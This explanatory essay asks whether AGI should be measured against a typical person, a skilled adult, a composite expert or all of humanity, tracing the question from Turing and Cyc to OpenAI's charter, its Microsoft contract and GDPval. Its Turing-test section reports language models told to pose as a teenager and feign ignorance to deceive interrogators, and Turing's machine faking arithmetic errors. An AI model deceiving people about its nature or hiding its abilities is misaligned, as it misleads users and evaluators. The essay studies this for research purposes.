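# Should artificial general intelligence match one typical human or all human knowledge combined?

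## What it means to compare a machine with one person or with all people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above some human standard. Cognitive tasks include writing, calculating, planning and learning a new skill. Most definitions leave out physical tasks, such as carrying furniture. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one job. For example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, played chess at the highest level but could do nothing else.

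Researchers disagree about which human standard to use. An ordinary adult can write a passable letter and do some arithmetic but cannot read an X-ray. A radiologist can read the X-ray but is probably no better than the ordinary adult at translating a contract from Korean. "Human-level" AI could therefore refer to very different machines. A developer who announces it may have in mind the ordinary adult, the radiologist, or an imaginary person who can both read X-rays and translate Korean.

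The dispute is about how well a machine performs, regardless of how it works internally. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from "human-level" intelligence, which achieves comparable results; a system can have either without the other.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and AGI could each make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can fill nearly any industrial or military role that would otherwise require "a human intelligence".

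That last phrase reads as if one human intelligence were much like another, but hardly anyone could do well at everything Gubrud lists: running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data, and planning a battle. On a literal reading, then, his machine needs the skills of several professions. He did not say so, and had little need to for his purpose, because he was worried that factories and armies would stop depending on people at all.

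AI researchers did not notice the paper, and a second group came up with the same phrase a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he emailed friends for suggestions in "2002 or so", and Shane Legg, his former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates Legg's suggestion to 2001. Goertzel said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he felt the name "lacked a certain pizazz", but nobody sent him a better one.

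Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and wanted to return to its original goal of broadly capable machines. The term "artificial general intelligence" suited that aim, but Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a pejorative because it implied that everyone else was doing lesser work.

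In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that resulted, Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI "loosely speaking" as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a range of complex problems in different settings, and can learn to deal with unfamiliar ones. Legg's definition, unlike theirs, refers to people. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things "people can typically do". He explained that he had first meant "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field of study, but people then began to ask when AGI would arrive, which required a definition. He said that perhaps it was a mistake not to have supplied one.

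Legg's wording still leaves two questions open, "what tasks?" and "which people?", as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which Legg co-authored.

### From the typical human to everyone at once

The possible answers to "which people?" run from modest to enormous:

1. A typical human is an adult near the middle of the general population, without special training in the task.
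2. A skilled adult already has the skill under test: a fluent writer of English, say, in a test of English writing.
3. The best individual is one real person, the strongest all-rounder anyone can find.
4. A composite expert is an imaginary person whose score comes from different specialists, each tested in their own field.
5. All of humanity combined means either the knowledge of all people pooled or the work they could do by cooperating.

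Recent papers compare AGI with very different human standards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at about the level of the median person today. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the abilities of well-educated individuals, while Morris and colleagues grade systems by percentiles of skilled adults. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) used "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", which sets the bar well above a composite of the best experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, cites one definition based on "a typical human" and another based on the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. It advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications. Definitions rarely use the best individual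 as the bar, possibly because nobody knows who that is.

Morris and colleagues distinguish depth, how well a system does a given task compared with people, from breadth, the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level. Choosing a comparison group sets the depth a machine needs, but its breadth also has to be specified with a list of tasks. No human played chess better than Deep Blue, for example, but a six-year-old could do a wider range of tasks.

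"All of humanity combined" can also mean two things, what people know in total or what they can do together. Suppose five colleagues each know 100 facts about their company. All five share 40 of these, and each knows 60 that the others don't. Together they know 40 + 5 × 60 = 340 facts, more than three times what any one of them knows. A machine that stored all 340 would match the group's pooled knowledge. It might still be unable to run the company, because that takes people who divide the work, notice one another's mistakes and find out things none of them knew.

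A machine with one person's knowledge could also do the work of many people if it were copied. Gubrud pointed out that people could copy an intelligent machine without a "20-year educational process" and network the copies in "armies" to work on large problems. A thousand copies of a machine with one doctor's ability could see a thousand patients at once, rivaling a hospital system in volume of work, but together they would know no more medicine than that one doctor.

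### Five people and five tasks

An example with invented scores helps show how far apart these standards are. Five people, and then a machine, take the same five tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Essay | Algebra | Medical diagnosis | Spanish translation | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, journalist | 90 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Ben, mathematics teacher | 50 | 95 | 20 | 15 | 70 | 50 |
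| Chloe, doctor | 75 | 70 | 95 | 40 | 30 | 62 |
| David, translator | 80 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| Elif, programmer | 55 | 75 | 15 | 20 | 95 | 52 |
| Average person | 70 | 62 | 36 | 48 | 46 | 52.4 |
| Composite expert | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Machine | 85 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 70 | 74 |

The average person's score on each task is the mean of that column; for diagnosis, it is (30 + 20 + 95 + 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 36. The best single person is Chloe, whose mean score is 62, ten points above Elif's. The composite expert has the highest score from each column: Ana's for the essay, Ben's for algebra, Chloe's for diagnosis, David's for translation and Elif's for the program. The mean of these scores is 94.

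The machine beats the average person on all five tests but loses to the composite expert on all five, by 5 points in the essay and 35 in diagnosis. Its scores therefore reach human level by the first standard but fall well short of it by the second.

Whether the machine has matched Chloe depends on whether "matched" means overall or on every test. Its mean score is 12 points higher than hers, but she beats it by 35 points in diagnosis. The machine does better overall than anyone in the table, but on every test at least one person outscores it.

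A "typical" score could mean the median or the mean. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median, the middle score when people are ranked. Among these five people, the median for diagnosis is only 20 because four of them know little medicine, but Chloe's 95 raises the mean to 36. A machine that scored 25 would therefore pass only if the median were the standard.

The skilled-adult standard is less intuitive. If only Ana and David speak Spanish well, the standard for translation is their mean score, 82.5. The machine scores 75, which is below that standard but above the scores of four of the five people. In diagnosis, only Chloe has training, so the standard is 95. Applying the skilled-adult standard to every column sets a bar that no individual in the table could clear, even though "skilled adult" sounds like one ordinary person.

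### Why the standard is hard to pin down

The table is simpler than real life, but it has the two features that make the comparison difficult. Scores within a column vary widely, and no person scores high in every column. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) lists causes of such differences among real people, including culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools.

The choice of standard matters less if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Scientific American reports that this pattern is fairly well established for cognitive questions. If the correlation were perfect, the same person would be best at every task, and the best individual would be identical to the composite expert. The weaker the correlation, the more the composite expert surpasses any real person. Many psychologists attribute the correlation to a single underlying ability called the "g factor",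 but Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes this. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, denies that general intelligence exists at all. She argues that some abilities work against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

Human scores also change over time. Lupyan observes that high-school students now pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, and he sees no reason to think today's students are more intelligent. They inherited more knowledge and spent their school years on different things. *From AGI to ASI* points out that if people may use any tool they can build, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so they would always equal the machine. To avoid this absurd result, its definition refers to the humans of today,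 which means someone will have to measure human performance again as people and their tools change.

### How much damage the vagueness does

Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a theoretical definition of AGI. His first reason is that "human" gives no fixed reference point, because there is no standard mix of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed allowance of time and tools. His second is that humans would not count as general even with a fixed reference point, because they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and do well mostly on the kinds of task their surroundings have prepared them for.

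He does offer a replacement. A claim of generality makes sense once the claimant states a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The basic measure is expected performance over those tasks. For the five tests above it comes down to a weighted mean,

G = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅,

where each s is a score, each w is the share of the work that the task makes up, and the shares add to 1. The table's last column gives every task a share of one fifth.

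The scores don't have to be weighted at one fifth each. A hospital might count diagnosis three times, which would raise Chloe's mean to (75 + 70 + 3 × 95 + 40 + 30) ÷ 7 = 71.4 and lower the machine's to 70. She would then be ahead, though no score has changed. To this extent Majumdar is right that we can't say whether a machine is "better than the best person" until someone says what the work consists of.

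The same exercise shows where his objection is weak. The machine beats the average person on every test and trails the composite expert on every test, so changing the weights can't reverse either result. When the gap runs the same way on all the tasks anyone cares about, a loose phrase like "better than most people" is good enough. "Tall" is vague too, but people use it without much trouble for basketball players. Vagueness leaves the comparison undecided when the machine is better than a real person at some tasks and worse at others, and most of the disputed claims about AI are of that kind.

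Clear cases also depend on which tasks are on the list. If we add a sixth test on which people do well and the machine does badly, the machine no longer beats the average person on everything. In 2025, Legg gave the real example of counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram, which people did easily and the AI systems of the time did not. Majumdar proves a general version of this problem, showing that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

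Many others share his complaint that humans are not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition based only on humanity cannot be called general, and that imitating humans is too limited a goal for the field. Goertzel conceded long ago that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. But this is an objection to the word "general" in AGI, not to comparing machines with people. Legg says that he wanted a word for machines "general to the extent that people's intelligence is general", and someone deciding whether to give a machine a job that people now do doesn't need it to solve every conceivable problem.

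*Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes, more mildly than Majumdar, that human level is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold", and the arithmetic supports this. A standard with several thresholds is still usable if people say which one they mean. Burnell and colleagues propose specifying the threshold by giving the same tasks to a stated sample of adults and reporting what share of them the system outperforms. This would be an informative comparison, and a sociological one in Majumdar's sense.

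The harm comes when the claimant doesn't state the comparison group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that definitions based on human performance have a sound practical defense. If a system does expert-grade work across much of what people are paid for, demanding further proof of generality can look like metaphysics. The paper still marks these definitions down because the word "human" lets a claimant pick "a favorable reference class". The seller of the machine in the table could truthfully say that it diagnoses illness far better than the average person, 60 against 36, and better than four people out of five, without mentioning that the fifth is the doctor.

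## Early goals: an average person and a store of all knowledge

Decades before anyone wrote about artificial general intelligence, some people wanted a machine that could pass for one human being, and others wanted to collect all human knowledge in one place.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. In its place Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game:

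1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator questions them both. They type their answers, so that their voices give nothing away.
3. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator.
4. A machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now go wrong as often as before.

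Later in the article, a man plays the woman's part. This version is close to what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine and has to say which is the human.

Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the game so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, read this as a forecast that machines would pass 30% of the time by 2000.

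The word "average" in this forecast describes the judge. Turing did not say how clever or articulate the human player should be, although a cleverer or more articulate player would be harder for the machine to compete with. He did make it clear that the machine only has to resemble one person. In his sample dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet because it "never could write poetry". That is a good answer in Turing's test, since many people can't write poetry, but it would earn no marks on a poetry task in a test of specific skills.

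The next question in the dialogue is a sum, 34957 + 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that an interrogator could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. Computers in 1950 could already do arithmetic far faster than people, and they would have to hide that speed to win the game.

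Turing saw that this was unfair to the machine. A man who pretended to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise lose the game because it thinks differently from us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. On his account, a win counts in the machine's favor, though a machine may lose only because it is unlike a person.

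### Minsky's disputed forecast

Darrach (1970) profiled a Stanford Research Institute robot in *Life* magazine. The article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky said the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then teach itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

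Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who examined old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, found the denial in several sources. Two histories of AI report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. However, the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981.

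The denial is weak evidence by itself because it came from the man whose forecast failed, but there are other reasons to doubt the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the project, said his team was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

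Minsky was certainly optimistic. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The *Life* quotation adds a much earlier date and the average human being, and these two details have the weakest evidence. Darrach reported that other researchers agreed such a machine was coming, with many saying "give us 15 years". But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

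The forecast, whoever wrote it, doesn't explain how a machine of average intelligence could turn itself into a genius, when an average person can't design an AI system. The machine's speed might make up the difference, but the quotation includes no argument for that. The statistician I. J. Good had avoided this problem in 1959 by starting from a machine with the specialist skill to design a better one.

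Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also referred to a single person in his famous 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, so he was not predicting that machines would replace them. Read literally, though, the phrase describes a composite expert, much as Gubrud's list of jobs did later.

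### From Wells's encyclopedia to expert systems

In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of essays and lectures, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopedia. Specialists and editors would collect, summarize and continually revise what was known in every field, and microfilm would make it cheap to keep copies all over the world. Wells complained that much of the knowledge governments and voters needed already existed but was scattered among people and libraries where few could use it.

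Wells's "brain" would not think. In the earlier example of five colleagues, he would have written down all 340 facts and given everyone a copy. It makes little sense to ask whether such a store is as clever as one person.

Expert systems, which AI researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, could draw conclusions from the knowledge they held. They consisted mainly of a collection of if-then rules, usually based on interviews with specialists, and a program that applied the rules to a particular case. MYCIN, a system built at Stanford in the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections. A rule might be that if a bacterium has a certain shape and reacts to a stain in a certain way, there is some evidence that it belongs to a particular species. The program chained such rules together to identify the likely cause of an infection and recommend an antibiotic.

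Expert systems made money. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, says AI turned from general problem-solving to expert programs during the 1970s partly because general systems were very hard to build.

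An expert system could therefore match a skilled adult in one narrow task and do nothing else. In the earlier table of five people and five tests, MYCIN might have earned part of Chloe's 95 in diagnosis and zero on the other four tests. A thousand such systems together would cover more tasks, but none would have the ordinary knowledge that a doctor uses without noticing. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to say that a medical program given a description of a rusty old car might diagnose measles. Such a program would have rules about spots but no rule that cars don't catch diseases.

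### Cyc and what everyone already knows

In 1984 Lenat began the Cyc project to supply the missing knowledge. He worked at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The name Cyc comes from "encyclopedia", but Lenat mainly wanted to encode what encyclopedias leave out. An article on Napoleon gives the date of his death but doesn't mention that he remained dead afterward, that he had a mother, or that he could not be in Paris and Moscow at the same time, because the writer assumes that readers know this. A computer program lacks this knowledge, so it can't draw even the simplest conclusions from the article.

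Lenat's team wrote these facts in a formal language based on logic, so that a program could reason with them. The fact about death might look like this:

if Dead(x, t₁) and t₂ is later than t₁, then Dead(x, t₂).

A program can work out from that rule and the date in the article that Napoleon did not attend a dinner in 1830. But the rule fails for a patient whom doctors revive after cardiac arrest, and for a character in a ghost story. Writing every exception into every rule would be hopeless, so Cyc's developers divided the knowledge into contexts, each with its own assumptions. For example, vampires could exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in the context of a hospital.

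Lenat reported in *Communications of the ACM* that by 1995 his team had spent a "person-century" on Cyc and had entered about a million commonsense statements by hand, covering roughly 100,000 general concepts. Cyc had more than a thousand times as many statements as MYCIN had rules. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but his company, Cycorp, was still adding knowledge decades later, when Cyc had tens of millions of statements. Cycorp found paying customers for particular applications, but Cyc never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had intended.

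What every adult knows is harder to write down than medicine, partly because a specialty has limits. MYCIN's developers could leave out everything except infections, whereas almost any everyday fact may matter in understanding an ordinary story. Doctors also study from textbooks and have to justify their decisions to colleagues, so much of their knowledge is already in words. By contrast, people rarely teach children explicitly that the dead stay dead, and an adult who has never had to state this fact may not think of it when an interviewer asks what she knows.

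People also need everyday knowledge to choose between meanings. In the *Life* article, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert complains that it takes a page of instructions to tell a machine that when Mary "had a little lamb" she didn't have it for lunch. Given Darrach's record with quotations, Papert may not have used those words, but the difficulty is real, because "had" can mean "ate" and grammar alone doesn't rule that out. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) argued that much expert thinking is simpler than what ordinary children do when they play.

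The two early goals overlap more than they seem to. Lenat set out to build a store of general knowledge and spent most of his effort on the everyday knowledge that a typical person already has. A machine can hold a great deal of specialist knowledge and still fall short of an average adult, so it can make progress toward "all human knowledge" without first matching an average person. Language models later learned much of this everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it as rules.

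### A language model plays a nineteen-year-old

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tried Turing's game on such models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median length of eight messages.

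The four systems tested were GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. All of them replied after a delay that imitated the time a person takes to read and type. For a 20-character answer to a 40-character message, the delay was about eight seconds plus a random pause for thought. Turing had similarly allowed 30 seconds for his sum.

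GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules of the game and recent news. The longer version added the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and is a bit nerdy and introverted. The model had to use some slang, leave off final periods and usually answer in fewer than five words. The instructions also told it that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to.

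A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
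| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both models passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% each time. Without the persona, both models passed among the Prolific workers but failed among the undergraduates, who may have been harder to fool because they could ask about life on their own campus.

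A machine could also pass by this rule because the interrogators weren't paying attention and guessed at random. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators identified the human in 77% of its games. The results also show that Turing's 30% forecast is a lenient pass mark. ELIZA, a 60-year-old chatbot, came within a few points of it among the Prolific workers, and GPT-4.5 without the persona exceeded it overall while clearly losing to the human players.

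The same researchers had already run an easier version. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators talked to one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games. In earlier two-partner tests of older models, which Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. The repeat with Prolific workers makes it unlikely that the 2025 result was a quirk of one group of students. But the test lasted only five minutes, and the interrogators were not experts in catching machines and got no reward for guessing correctly. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and paid incentives.

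### Why it helped to act like one person

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without making the model any more knowledgeable. If the game measured knowledge or reasoning, telling the model to act less knowledgeable should not have helped. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a player human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. One explained that the player "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass as human, Turing's machine had to make arithmetic mistakes, and a language model must also feign ignorance of history, chemistry and most of the world's languages.

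We can't tell from the experiment how much the feigned ignorance contributed, though, because the persona also changed the model's age, spelling, manner and length of reply. Interrogators cited style more often than anything else, and very short answers give them less evidence to judge. A cleaner comparison would keep the slang and the short replies and remove only the line about world knowledge. GPT-4o never used the persona, so its 21% does not show that it would be worse than GPT-4.5 at playing it.

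Some critics might credit the people who wrote the persona rather than the model. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train a model to behave this way by default and because the ease of changing its behavior is part of its flexibility. Their reply is fair as a point about the model's acting ability. But they chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so the result shows what a good performance looks like, not how human these models seem in ordinary use.

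The persona is one particular teenager, not a typical human, and interrogators picked him as the human over real people almost three times out of four. GPT-4.5 can't have been more human than real people, so it must have matched how the interrogators expected a human to sound. Some even picked ELIZA as the human because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence.

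A developer who aimed for a high score in this game would have reason to make a model hide most of its knowledge, while someone consulting Wells's encyclopedia would want the opposite. The lower score without the persona also isn't evidence that GPT-4.5 is less capable than an ordinary student. Turing acknowledged that a machine might lose because it thinks differently from a person, and it can also lose because it shows more knowledge than a person would have.

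## OpenAI: from economically valuable work to limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition however little it resembled a person, whereas Turing required a machine to resemble one in conversation.

### Why nobody could meet the charter's standard

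*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's test of professional work, counts 831 occupations in the US government's wage statistics for May 2024. "Most" of them means at least 416. A person who mastered one new occupation a year would need 416 years to learn that many, and would still have to outperform the people already working in each one.

Counting occupations rather than workers may exaggerate the difficulty. Many people work as cashiers or clerks, jobs that take weeks rather than years to learn, so a quick learner could perhaps do the jobs that half of all workers hold, though only one at a time. But a newcomer with three weeks of training is usually worse than an experienced cashier, so being able to do a job doesn't mean outperforming the people in it.

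OpenAI did not specify which humans the machine must outperform. The natural reading is the people who do each job for a living, so the standard is a skilled adult in every occupation. Together, these workers come close to the composite expert, but they are ordinary practitioners rather than the best in each field. Some researchers prefer to call a machine that can match all these workers "economy-level AI".

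The word "most" makes the charter's standard easier to meet in one way, because a machine may fail completely at the rest of the work. Suppose a machine scores 96 in algebra, translation and programming on the tests from the earlier table, but zero in the essay and in diagnosis. If the five kinds of work are worth the same, the machine outperforms the specialists at most of the work and qualifies as AGI, even though every person in the table writes a better essay and diagnoses illness better.

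Paraphrases have changed the charter's standard a good deal. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published in the same month as the charter, said OpenAI wanted to make machines "smarter than people". A later page on OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, similarly refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2025) reported that the definition covered most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" and required the machine only to equal a human. The charter requires the machine to outperform people, and it doesn't exclude physical work such as bricklaying or nursing. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

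The definition also determined when OpenAI would have to keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. With a lower standard for AGI, the promise would apply earlier, perhaps by many years.

### A coworker of median ability

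Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described AGI much more modestly, as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". In September 2023, after the phrase appeared in a magazine profile, critics took it to mean that AGI would replace people of middling skill. A summary on the site of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, identifies the magazine as New York, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing about replacing* (2023), posted on September 28, name the New Yorker.

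A median human may not make a good coworker. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler points out that the median IQ is 100 and guesses that a competent colleague in demanding office work needs about 120. He thinks the more important part of Altman's phrase is that an employer can train such a person to do almost anything.

This ability to learn partly reconciles the coworker description with the charter. While a median person fills one job, such as bookkeeper or dispatcher, a company could copy a median machine and train each copy for a different job, and together the copies might cover much of the economy. But they would not be much use as lawyers or programmers if a median person can't become good at law or programming, and in the jobs they did learn they would match the average worker, not outperform him.

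In a 2024 interview, Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and that he and the interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived, according to Scientific American. This is a sensible view of a technology that improves gradually, but it was awkward for OpenAI because its agreement with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### What a declaration of AGI was worth

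When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would sell some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. According to Fortune, Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

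A financial test would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early. Willison quotes a December 2024 press report that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this sum was added to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

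The $100 billion profit threshold is plainly wrong as a definition of intelligence. A narrow product could earn that much if enough people bought it, and a machine that outperformed everyone at everything might earn very little if competitors sold the same thing and drove the price down. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because profits are easier to estimate than intelligence is to define, and early investors would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full.

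On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Six months later they removed AGI from the main terms. The table shows the changes that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
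| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's products through other cloud companies | Microsoft keeps exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud interface until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud company |

Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A few experts could therefore have ended payments and rights worth billions of dollars. The announcement did not identify the experts or the test they would apply.

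As late as February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition of AGI remained the same. On April 27 they published the new terms, and both Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that AGI was here, but by then such a statement no longer affected the payments.

The definition had also become less prominent in OpenAI's descriptions of itself. The 2018 charter uses the abbreviation "AGI" twelve times and defines it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the new Microsoft terms, uses it twice without defining it.

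### GDPval: one model against 44 professions

OpenAI had meanwhile built GDPval, a test that comes close to the charter's idea of economically valuable work. The company presents it as the next step after exam questions and programming problems. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include compliance officers, film editors and real estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

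People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI required at least four. It also looked for a record of promotion and recognition. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A professional needs about seven hours on average to complete one.

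OpenAI's main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. The grading works as follows:

1. The professional's finished work serves as the human baseline.
2. The AI model receives the same request and files and produces its own version. Each model does this three times.
3. Another professional from the same occupation sees the versions without labels and ranks them. This takes over an hour per comparison.
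4. Three people grade each of the model's attempts, which makes nine comparisons per task.

The versions were unlabeled, but the graders could sometimes guess which one a machine had written, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The best model in the first results, from 2025, was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

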